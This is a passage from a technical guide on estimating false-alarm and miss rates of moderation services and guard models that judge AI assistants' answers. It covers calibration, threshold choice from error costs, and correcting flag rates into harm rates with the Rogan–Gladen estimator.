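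Labelling mistakes can also badly distort the estimated number of misses. If the labellers wrongly marked just 1% of the harmless answers in the sample as harmful, they would add ten false finds to the five real ones and triple the estimate. A third person should therefore reread every unflagged answer that anyone has marked harmful, even when the first two labellers agree.

This is also the main risk in letting a language model do the labelling. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of Shen and colleagues' study and used GPT-5-mini to label new texts. When tested on the original, human-labelled texts, the model labelled 748 of the 4,197 non-hateful ones (about 18%) as hateful. It agreed with the human labels 86% of the time overall, which may be good enough for ranking detectors on a set where half the texts are hateful. But with an 18%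 false-alarm rate, a sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would produce about 180 false alarms, making the five real cases hard to find.

#### Labelling more answers near the threshold

The team can narrow the interval by labelling more answers that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. Suppose 400 of the 9,700 unflagged answers scored between 0.2 and 0.5. The random sample included 41 of them, and these contained four of the sample's five misses. The team labels the remaining 359 and finds 35 more misses, so it has found all 39 misses in that band.

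For the other 9,300 answers, the estimate still comes from the random sample, which had one miss in 959. That implies about 10 misses, with a 95% interval from 0 to 54. Adding the two parts gives about 49 misses, the same as before, but the interval for *m* shrinks from 13%–52% to about 28%–47%. If the team had instead used the 359 extra labels on randomly chosen unflagged answers, it could have expected an interval of about 16%–50%.

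The team must estimate the misses in each band separately and then add the results. It has found 40 misses in 1,359 labelled answers, or 2.9%. Applying that share to all 9,700 answers would give 285 misses, nearly six times too many.

The method relies on the service giving middling scores to the bad answers it misses. But an answer with bad medical advice, which the service has no category for, may score 0.01. The team can't find such answers with the extra labels, so it still needs a fairly large random sample of the lower-scoring answers, which account for most of the remaining uncertainty.

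### What vendors publish about accuracy

A team might hope to skip this work by looking up the vendor's error rates. In June 2026 OpenAI published figures for its current moderation model in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*. They are values of AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, one lowers the threshold step by step from 1 to 0 and plots precision against recall at each step. A lower threshold catches more of the harmful texts but usually lets in more false alarms. With *P<sub>k</sub>* and *R<sub>k</sub>* for precision and recall at step *k*, the area is approximately

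$$\text{AUPRC}\approx\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

which is an average of precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1. One that assigns scores at random gets roughly the share of harmful texts in the test set.

| OpenAI category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
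| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.826 |
| Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 |
| Illicit advice involving violence | 0.725 |
| Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.673 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

The figures suggest that the model separates sexual content from other text much better than it separates threats or instructions for self-harm. Even that comparison is uncertain, because AUPRC tends to fall when a category is rare in the test set, and OpenAI doesn't report what share of the test set each category makes up.

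The team can't get *f* or *m* from the table either. AUPRC averages over all thresholds, while an evaluator uses one, and OpenAI doesn't give the thresholds behind its true-or-false flags or the error rates at those thresholds. Precision and F1 also depend on what share of the test set is harmful. The error rates that give a precision of 34% on A's answers would give 97% on a test set in which half the items were harmful.

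The test data are also old. OpenAI ran the tests for the model's release in September 2024 and says they don't cover more recent datasets or models. It links to a public dataset as the source of its test samples. Choi and colleagues describe that dataset as having labels for eight categories, so it is unclear what text the other five figures come from.

Microsoft compared its Foundry evaluators with human labellers, according to its transparency note. For each of the four risks, the labellers and the automated evaluator graded the same 500 English single-turn texts on the scale from 0 to 7. Microsoft then counted how often the two grades matched exactly, to within one level, and to within two. The note reports the results without figures. The match rate was "high" for self-harm and sexual content and lower for violence and for hate and unfairness.

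This comparison would be hard to use even with numbers. A human grade of 5 and an automated grade of 3 count as a match within two levels, but at the default threshold the first fails and the second passes. The human graders and the evaluator also used guidelines that were once the same but had since diverged, most of all for hate and unfairness. Microsoft attributes the lower match rates partly to this divergence.

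Shared guidelines can help automated graders agree with people. In *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, people and automated graders used the same rules and agreed with a kappa of 0.86. An earlier method, which gave the grader one fixed prompt for every category, reached 0.69.

Microsoft offers a guide to handling false positives and false negatives in Azure AI Content Safety. In it, Microsoft advises customers to check a suspected error against its category definitions, try other severity thresholds or a custom category, and report any errors that remain. The guide contains no error rates. Checking errors against Microsoft's definitions also suits a customer of the filter better than an evaluator, who has to count harms outside those categories as misses.

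### Independent tests on model answers

Researchers have tested several of these services against human labels of language models' outputs. An early comparison is *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of whether models refuse unsafe requests. It reports each automated judge's agreement with people as kappa in percent, so 40% is well above chance. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, reached 40.8%, about the same as a simple keyword search (37.4%). *SORRY-Bench* found Perspective unsuitable for the task, while judges trained for the benchmark on human verdicts reached more than 80%. Much of the gap arises because the benchmark measures whether a model complies with an unsafe request, which it can do politely.

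Later tests show that results depend greatly on the kind of harm. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, that Choi and colleagues measured on six sets of model answers. It includes WildGuard, an openly available guard model, for comparison.

| Test set of answers | OpenAI | Azure | Perspective | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15.7 | 34.7 | 19.3 | 84.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 9.7 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 64.2 |
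| HarmBench | 20.6 | 35.2 | 7.1 | 86.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 84.1 | 37.1 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 37.1 | 26.6 | 4.1 | 75.8 |
| ExpGuardTest (finance, medicine, law) | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 77.4 |

The F1 of 0.6% in the last row means that OpenAI's service and Perspective missed practically every harmful answer. Only someone who knows the field would recognize the harm in these answers, which contain no abuse or gore. One prompt was a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so this is a request for help with misleading investors, which a general classifier is unlikely to recognize.

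There are reasons to discount the exact figures. Experts checked only the finance labels, so the language models' labels for medicine and law are unchecked. The researchers also built the test set to expose this weakness and to show off their own guard model, which scored 92.7%. They don't say which version of OpenAI's service they tested, which matters because the older text-only model had no category for illicit advice. Correcting these problems would be unlikely to raise the 0.6% score to an acceptable level.

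OpenAI's 84.1% on the Aegis 2.0 answers is harder to explain. It is the highest score of any tool Choi and colleagues tried on those answers, but the same service scored only 36.2% on the benchmark's prompts. The 84.1% may be a quirk of that test set or a mistake. They give separate false-alarm and miss rates for the guard models but only F1 for the hosted services, so readers can't check which kind of error changed.

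Those separate rates also show why a high F1 doesn't make a judge suitable for a well-behaved assistant. WildGuard's average false-alarm rate on the first five sets was 13.5%. At that rate, it would raise about 1,330 false alarms on A's roughly 9,850 harmless answers, compared with the hosted service's 197. It might do better on ordinary conversations than on tests full of dangerous requests, but the team would have to label some answers to find out.

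Hosted services seem to do much better on hate speech, which they were designed to detect. In Shen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's service caught 89.6% of the hateful texts, and 80.7% of the texts it flagged were hateful. Becker and colleagues reran the tests with OpenAI's newer model and got an F1 of 0.838, the same as they got for the older one. The newer model's F1 was 0.941 on texts from GPT-3.5 but 0.658 on texts from GPT-4. Becker and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same texts, so a team that sets its threshold in advance should expect slightly lower scores.

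Both studies removed refusals before testing, and the original removed 3,178 of 11,016 outputs this way. This makes sense for a study of hate speech detectors, but refusals may cause many of a careful assistant's false alarms. An *f* from either study could therefore be far too low or too high for such an assistant, even if the team cares only about hate.

*SoSBench* (2025), which tests models on hazardous scientific requests, compared OpenAI's service and several other judges with human labels of answers from six models. A judge based on GPT-5, with a prompt written for the benchmark, agreed most closely with the human labels. To get enough safe and unsafe answers, the researchers took 100 answers per model that Llama Guard had labeled safe and 100 that it had labeled unsafe. This is a sensible way to choose between judges, but the error rates apply only to that artificial mix of answers,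 so a team would have to reweight them before using them as *f* and *m*.

There is less evidence on Google's and Amazon's services. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Model Armor, which is separate from Perspective, on English answers to general safety prompts. Model Armor's AUPRC was 0.67, compared with 0.92 for Llama Guard 3. The paper also tested OpenAI's and Azure's services, but only on prompts.

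*LionGuard 2* (2025) tests Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a separate service from Comprehend, on a benchmark of Singaporean text. Guardrails' F1 ranged from 24.6% to 71.2% depending on the category, and OpenAI's ranged from 19.6% to 61.4%. The text is closer to forum posts than to an assistant's answers, so these figures give only a rough idea of how well either service would judge AI outputs.

### When people disagree about what is harmful

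All these tests treat the human label as the truth. Sometimes labellers disagree because one of them misread the answer or forgot a rule in the guide, and a short conversation settles it. Other times, both understand the answer and the guide but still disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

Tasawong and colleagues asked four people to label each prompt and answer about cultural taboos in South-East Asia. Some Thai labellers considered criticism of the royal family safe and others considered it unsafe. Thai law punishes insults to the royal family but does not forbid criticism, so the law doesn't settle the question. The researchers gave a third label, "sensitive", to items without a clear majority.

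They then had to score classifiers that can only answer "safe" or "harmful", so they counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. Both choices are defensible, but a classifier that labels a sensitive answer safe is wrong only because they chose to count such answers as harmful.

The same thing can happen with A. The two labellers disagreed on 30 of the 300 flagged answers and on 4 of the 1,000 unflagged ones. Suppose these were all real disagreements about the definition, where a third vote would produce a majority but not settle the dispute. The table shows the results if the team counts all the disputed answers as harmful, or none of them.

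| | Disputed answers count as harmful | Disputed answers count as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers among the 300 flagged | 120 | 90 |
| Harmful answers in the unflagged sample | 7 | 3 |
| Estimated misses among the 9,700 | 68 | 29 |
| Precision | 40% | 30% |
| Miss rate *m* | 36% | 24% |
| False-alarm rate *f* | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The service's flags are the same in both columns, but its miss rate is 36% under one definition of harm and 24% under the other. Neither figure is the true miss rate. More labels would reduce the sampling error within each column, but they would not remove the difference between the two rates, which comes from the definitions.

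If the disputes cluster around one issue, such as criticism of a monarch, the team can make a ruling, add it to the guide and relabel the affected answers. The new *f* and *m* depend on that ruling, so the team should publish it with them. If the team can't justify a ruling, it should report both columns. It should also keep each person's original labels so that readers who disagree with the ruling can recalculate the rates.

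## Choosing a threshold and reading scores as probabilities

The team has been flagging every answer that scores above 0.5. A different threshold would change the rates of flags, false alarms and misses. To choose a threshold sensibly, the team needs to know what the scores mean.

It is tempting to read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the answer is harmful. That is correct only if the scores are calibrated, which means that they match observed frequencies. In symbols, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

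$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{score}=p)=p$$

### Measuring calibration

The usual check for calibration is a reliability diagram. The team sorts labelled answers into bins by score and plots one point for each bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful answers on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high, and a point above it means they are too low.

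Here are three bins for assistant A. The shares come from the labels the team has already collected, and the average scores are invented.

| Score | Answers | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 9,300 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 400 | 0.320 | 0.098 | 0.222 |
| Above 0.5 | 300 | 0.740 | 0.343 | 0.397 |

All three points fall below the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE), the main measure that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, averages the gaps and weights each bin by its size:

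$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|h_b-\bar{s}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* the total, *h<sub>b</sub>* the share that are harmful and *s̄<sub>b</sub>* the average score. For A this gives 0.93 × 0.019 + 0.04 × 0.222 + 0.03 × 0.397, or about 0.038. (Most papers bin by the model's confidence in its own verdict, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe", and they compare that confidence with the share of correct verdicts.)

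The ECE is only 3.8% because 93% of the weight falls on answers that are obviously harmless. Among the flagged answers, the scores overstate the chance of harm by 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (0.40 here), which is more informative when harm is rare. The small gaps also add up. A team that read A's 10,000 scores as probabilities would add them up and expect 536 harmful answers, but the estimate from the labels is about 152.

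### Good ranking with poor calibration

A service ranks well if it gives harmful answers higher scores than harmless ones, even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. Squaring every score would keep the answers in the same order and so leave the AUPRC unchanged, but it would turn a correct probability of 0.8 into an incorrect 0.64. Conversely, a service that gave all of A's answers a score of 0.015 would be almost perfectly calibrated, since about 1.5% of them are harmful, but it would be useless for finding the harmful ones.

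Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found this combination in Perspective, a hosted service. They ran it on 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election, and five people labelled 1,000 of them. Perspective ranked the labelled tweets well, scoring a randomly chosen toxic tweet above a randomly chosen non-toxic one about 90% of the time. But a score of 0.7 corresponded to only about a 20% chance that most of the labellers would call the tweet toxic. That 20% is imprecise because the labellers disagreed widely, with the strictest calling 103 of the tweets toxic and the most lenient 12. Still, Perspective's scores were much too high by every labeller's standard.

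Newer guard models can have the same problem. In *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC, 94.1% against 92.7% for the researchers' own model, but its ECE was worse, at 13.8% against 8.8%. The AUPRCs that OpenAI publishes don't measure calibration either.

A flag rate depends only on how the scores rank the outputs and where the team sets the threshold, so a badly calibrated service can still produce a useful flag rate. Calibration matters when the team averages scores, reports a score as a probability, or assumes a threshold of 0.5 means "more likely harmful than not".

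### What each vendor's numbers mean

Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores to a dataset that was half toxic. At best, then, a score of 0.8 means that 80% of texts with that score would be toxic in a collection that is also half toxic. Vidgen and colleagues understood the main purpose of the normalisation to be keeping 0.8 a useful cut-off for moderators when Jigsaw updated the model.

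OpenAI's earlier documentation, quoted in a forum thread called *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that its moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's announcement of the current model, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), describes the scores as calibrated to the likelihood that content matches a category and promises more consistency across future models. However, OpenAI's current guide warns that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time" because the company plans to keep upgrading the model. None of these documents gives an ECE or describes the mix of content OpenAI used for calibration.

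Even a perfectly calibrated OpenAI score would give the probability that an answer fits OpenAI's category, not the team's definition of harm. The category scores alone also don't determine the probability that at least one category applies. If an answer scores 0.4 for harassment and 0.4 for violence, that probability could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how often the two occur together.

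Microsoft's severity levels are ordered ratings, so level 6 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 3 or twice as likely to be harmful. For violence, Microsoft places fictional or real accounts without graphic detail or glorification at levels 2 and 3, threats at 4 and 5, and praise for terrorist organisations at 6 and 7. At Foundry's default threshold of 3, threats therefore fail and a crime story without graphic detail passes. To get a probability from a level, the team has to label some answers at that level and calculate what share are harmful by its own definition.

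Using a confidence score as a severity rating also works badly. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, had a psychiatrist grade 516 posts from a suicide support forum on four levels of risk, and compared the grades with OpenAI's self-harm scores. The scores separated the two lower levels from the two upper ones with an F1 of 0.86, but putting every post in the upper levels would have achieved 0.79, because 65% of the posts belonged there. Using the scores to identify the exact level gave an average F1 of only 0.395 across the four levels and put too many posts in the most severe one. The posts came from people in distress rather than from an assistant, but the result fits OpenAI's description of the score as confidence.

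### How the rarity of harm changes a score

Suppose a service's scores are perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the texts are harmful. Among texts scored 0.8, harmful ones outnumber harmless ones by 4 to 1. Since the collection has equal numbers of each, a harmful text is four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score.

Only about 1.5% of A's answers are harmful, or roughly 150 harmful answers and 9,850 harmless ones. If 4% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones score about 0.8, then 6 harmful answers and about 98 harmless ones get that score. An answer with this score therefore has about a 6% chance of being harmful.

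The general formula, with *s* for the score, *π* for the harm rate and *p* for the corrected probability, is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

For a score of 0.8 the right-hand side is 4 × 0.015/0.985, or about 0.061, which again gives a probability of about 6%. A score of 0.95 means about 22%, and a score of 0.99 about 60%. An answer is more likely than not to be harmful only if it scores above 0.985.

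The calculation assumes that harmful answers resemble the harmful texts in the calibration set and harmless answers resemble the harmless ones, so that only the proportions differ. That is doubtful for an AI assistant. A calibration set of newspaper comments, for example, probably contains few harmless explanations of how bleach can kill you and little harmful medical advice in a polite tone. The formula is useful for showing how misleading a score can be, but the team should trust labels on its own assistant's answers more than the 6% figure.

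The same issue affects some guard models. Lek and colleagues' model compares how well "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text, then converts the result into a probability, assuming both labels are equally common. A team using it on an assistant that rarely produces unsafe text would need to apply the same correction.

### Evidence from language models and guard models

*Safety-Flag* measures error rates and calibration on the same items. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless, and asks each model whether to flag them. It covers general-purpose language models and guard models, but no hosted moderation endpoints.

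Its results show why a low ECE is a poor reason to choose a judge. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, at 12.7%, but also the highest miss rate, failing to flag 54% of the harmful content. Its confidence was close to its accuracy on harmless items (an ECE of 6%) but not on harmful ones (31%), a difference the overall figure doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless content, had the reverse pattern, with an ECE of 73% on harmless items and 3% on harmful ones.

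All the general-purpose models were overconfident, and the researchers corrected this with temperature scaling. The method converts a probability *p* to its log-odds, divides by a single number *T*, and converts back:

$$q=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With a temperature of *T* = 5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.71, 0.01 becomes 0.29, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and they reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

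No probability crossed 0.5, so no verdict changed. Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless content, but with lower probabilities. Verdicts can change at other thresholds. If a team flags everything above 0.8, the item that moved from 0.99 to 0.71 loses its flag unless the team lowers the threshold below 0.71.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. They left out hosted services because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, more than their accuracy justified. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for judging answers, and Liu and colleagues note that anything above 10% usually counts as poor.

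Calibration also depended on which model wrote the answers. In tests with jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. If hosted services behave similarly, a correction that the team fits on A's answers may be wrong for B's.

Temperature scaling helped less here than in *Safety-Flag*. It lowered the average ECE on answers from 22.7% to 19.4% for the original Llama Guard, but raised it from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, another guard model. This is probably because Liu and colleagues fitted the temperatures on one small benchmark and applied them to all the others, while *Safety-Flag* fitted them on half of its items and tested them on the other half. A team should therefore fit any correction on answers like the ones it wants to judge.

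### Fitting a recalibration curve

Vendors of hosted services don't usually reveal the raw outputs that temperature scaling needs, but the team can fit a curve to the scores themselves. Vidgen and colleagues did this for Perspective in four steps.

1. They scored the whole dataset and drew 50 tweets from each band of scores 0.05 wide, which gave 1,000 tweets.
2. Five people labelled each tweet without seeing its score, and the majority decided.
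3. They fitted a curve that converts each score into the observed chance that a tweet is toxic.
4. They refitted the curve on 80% of the labels and tested it on the other 20%.

Sampling evenly across the bands does not distort the curve, because each point on it depends only on the tweets with that score. The team must still estimate each band separately to get *f* and *m*.

The simplest way to fit the curve is to replace every score in a bin with the share of harmful answers in that bin, so A's answers above 0.5 would all get 0.34. Isotonic regression chooses the bins automatically and produces a step function that never decreases as scores rise. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve, σ(*az* + *b*), where *z* can be the log-odds of the score. It needs fewer labels but assumes the curve has a particular shape.

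Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with *b* fixed at zero, and it can't correct A's scores. Scores averaging 0.32 should fall to 0.10, and scores averaging 0.74 should fall to 0.34. A temperature above 1 would lower the higher scores but raise the lower ones, while a temperature below 1 would do the opposite. When harm is much rarer than the scores imply, the team needs a method that can lower all the scores.

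Vidgen and colleagues measured the improvement with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic). It fell from 0.25 to 0.06 on the held-out tweets. Most of that drop probably came from lowering the scores overall. If 5% of the tweets were toxic, giving every tweet a probability of 0.05 would produce a Brier score just under 0.05. Recalibration makes scores easier to interpret without making the service better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

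### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

The team can now decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. Call this number *λ*. *Safety-Flag* combines the two errors into an average cost per item:

$$R=(1-\pi)f+\pi\lambda m$$

The table applies this to A and gives total costs for 10,000 answers. The figures for 0.2 and 0.5 come from the team's labels, but those for 0.8 are invented.

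| Threshold | Flags | False alarms | Misses | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 5 | Cost if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 700 | 558 | 10 | 568 | 608 | **658** |
| 0.5 | 300 | 197 | 49 | 246 | **442** | 687 |
| 0.8 | 110 | 40 | 82 | **122** | 450 | 860 |

Each of the three thresholds is best for one value of *λ*. The familiar 0.5 is best only if a miss is between about 5 and 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The estimate of 10 misses below 0.2 is very uncertain, but those misses appear in all three rows, so they don't affect which threshold is best.

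With recalibrated scores the team can skip the table. Flagging an answer that has probability *p* of being harmful risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *λp*. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For *λ* = 10, the cut-off is about 9%. A's answers with scores between 0.2 and 0.5 have a 9.8% chance of being harmful, which is slightly above the cut-off, so the team should flag them, as the table shows.

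The right *λ* depends on how the team will use the flags. If someone will read every flagged answer, a false alarm takes a minute or two to check, while a miss may leave dangerous advice undiscovered, so *λ* should be high. If the team will publish the flag rate without further checks, false alarms are more serious because they make the assistant look worse than it is.

*FlexGuard* (2026) describes two shortcuts for setting thresholds on a guard model that scores risk from 0 to 100. One uses preset thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. The other tries every threshold on labelled examples and keeps the one that performs best, by default the one with the highest F1. Maximising F1 spares the team from deciding how bad each kind of error is, but the resulting threshold may not suit them. For A, F1 is 0.33 at a threshold of 0.2, 0.46 at 0.5 and 0.53 at 0.8, so this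 method would choose 0.8 even for a team that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Some judges produce scores that leave little choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its recall. Checking how the scores are spread will show whether moving the threshold can make any difference.

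### The vendor's flag as a policy choice

A vendor that returns a true-or-false flag has chosen for its customers how to balance false alarms against misses. OpenAI does this without publishing its cut-offs. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) found that an older version of OpenAI's service used a different threshold for each category. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user reports that an image was flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. One image is weak evidence about text, but it shows that customers can't safely assume a cut-off of 0.5.

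A filter may sensibly use different cut-offs for different categories. A company might reasonably block possible sexual content about children at a much lower score than a possible insult. But an evaluator may weigh false flags and misses differently, and can't explain a flag rate to readers without knowing the cut-off. The evaluator can estimate each category's cut-off from its own results by finding the lowest flagged score and the highest unflagged score. If there is a single cut-off, it lies between them. If some unflagged outputs score higher than some flagged ones, the flag depends on something besides the score.

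Microsoft publishes its default threshold and lets customers change it. Vidgen and colleagues cite a recommended threshold of 0.8 for Perspective, well above the 0.5 that became standard in research on language models. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked a threshold for each study and didn't report it.

### Fixing the threshold before comparing A and B

The team should choose its threshold before it sees how A and B compare. The invented figures below show why.

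| Threshold | A's flags | B's flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 700 | 520 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 240 |
| 0.8 | 110 | 125 |

B looks better at 0.2 and 0.5, and A looks slightly better at 0.8, so a team that picked its threshold after seeing this table could favour either assistant. The team should write down the threshold and the value of *λ* it is based on in advance, and use the same threshold for both assistants. Ideally, it chooses the threshold on one part of the labelled answers and estimates *f* and *m* on the rest, because a threshold tends to look better on the answers used to choose it. If there are too few harmful answers to split, considering only a few round values limits this bias. A change to the vendor's model can make an old threshold unsuitable, so the choice applies only to the version the team tested.

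The team should then report the flag rates at several thresholds and mark the chosen one. Small counts are especially sensitive to the threshold. Vidgen and colleagues found that one parliamentary candidate received 10 toxic tweets at a threshold of 0.7 but only 2 at 0.8, and that the threshold also affected the dates on which the abuse seemed to occur. But for a candidate with 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 and the recalibrated scores gave similar patterns over time.

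The gap of 15 flags between A and B at a threshold of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. A's higher flag rate at 0.5 comes entirely from answers scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, where A has 190 and B has 115. By A's labels, 157 of those 190 answers are false alarms.

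## Turning flags into a harm rate and comparing two models

A flag rate includes false alarms and leaves out misses. A team that has estimated *f* and *m* from human labels can correct for both to get a harm rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Let *π* be the harm rate and *r* the flag rate. The service flags a share 1 − *m* of the harmful answers and a share *f* of the harmless ones, so

$$r=\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f$$

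Collecting the terms that contain *π* gives

$$r=f+\pi(1-m-f)$$

Even a model that never wrote anything harmful would have a flag rate of *f*. Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *m* − *f* leaves the harm rate:

$$\pi=\frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen derived for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is "a bad estimate" of the share who have the disease.

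With the error rates rounded to *f* = 2% and *m* = 30%, the two assistants come out as follows:

$$\pi_A=\frac{0.030-0.020}{0.68}\approx 1.5\%\qquad\qquad \pi_B=\frac{0.024-0.020}{0.68}\approx 0.6\%$$

Model A has 1.25 times as many flags as Model B but 2.5 times the harm rate, because about two percentage points of each flag rate are false alarms. Removing them leaves 1.0 point for A and 0.4 for B.

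A's harm rate is far more sensitive to *f* than to *m*. The labels only narrowed *m* to between 13% and 52%, and across that whole range the harm rate stays between 1.2% and 2.2%. Raising *f* from 1.5% to 2.2% changes it as much. This is because harm is rare, so there are few harmful answers to miss and thousands of harmless ones to flag by mistake.

The formula adds nothing for A, because *f* and *m* came from labels on A's own answers, and those labels already gave an estimate of about 152 harmful answers, or 1.5%. The formula is useful for unlabelled answers, such as B's, but only if A's error rates hold for them.

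### When error rates do not carry over

Small changes in B's false-alarm rate have large effects on its estimated harm rate. Here *m* stays at 30%.

| B's false-alarm rate | B's harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 2.3% | 0.15% |

In the first row, B is as harmful as A, and with any lower *f*, B is more harmful. B's 240 flags are compatible with every row. The values of *f* in these rows span less than one percentage point, while Shen and colleagues found that Perspective's false-alarm rates on two GPT models differed by about 35 points.

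High agreement with people does not solve this. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on 97.5% of a model's answers can still score the model up to 2.5 points too high or too low. The errors could go in opposite directions for two models, so such a judge is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 5 points. The service's accuracy on A was 97.5%, and A and B differ by much less than 5 points.

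Fiedler shows that using the same error rates for two models can reverse their ranking. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as judge and one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Giving each model its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma 3's answers, so 1 − *m* − *f* (Youden's *J*) was close to zero. The estimate divides by this number, which magnifies every error in the numerator.

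Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning against sharing error rates. The biology data would have failed this check. The maths data passed, but the shared rates still produced a gap of 8.9 points between two models whose true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

The check is even weaker when harm is rare. If B's *f* is 2.3% instead of 2.0%, *J* drops only from 0.680 to 0.677, a change too small to notice, but B's harm rate falls by three quarters. The team would have to compare *f* itself, and measuring B's *f* that precisely takes labels on B's answers. Epidemiologists have reached a similar position on comparing groups of patients. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula within each group, using that group's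 own error rates unless there is reason to assume the rates are equal. The team has no such reason for A and B, so each model needs its own labelled sample.

### How uncertain a corrected rate is

Suppose the service flagged 20 of a separate set of 1,000 harmless answers, giving an *f* of 2%. The usual 95% interval for *f* is 1.13% to 2.87%. Even with *m* fixed at 30%, A's harm rate could then be anywhere from 2.7% (at the lowest *f*) to 0.2% (at the highest).

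A full interval also has to allow for chance in the flag rate and in *m*. The variance that Rogan and Gladen derived, as Edwards and colleagues give it, is in this notation

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{(1-m-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{N}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2f(1-f)}{n_0}+\frac{\pi^2m(1-m)}{n_1}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of answers scored, and *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers behind the estimates of *f* and *m*. With 10,000 answers scored, 1,000 harmless labels and 100 harmful ones, A's harm rate is 1.5% plus or minus 1.4 points. The uncertainty in *f* accounts for 85% of the variance, the flag rate for 13% and *m* for 2%. Sending the service another million answers would remove only the 13%.

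Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with the same problem. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the false-alarm rate was based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive, so the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself.

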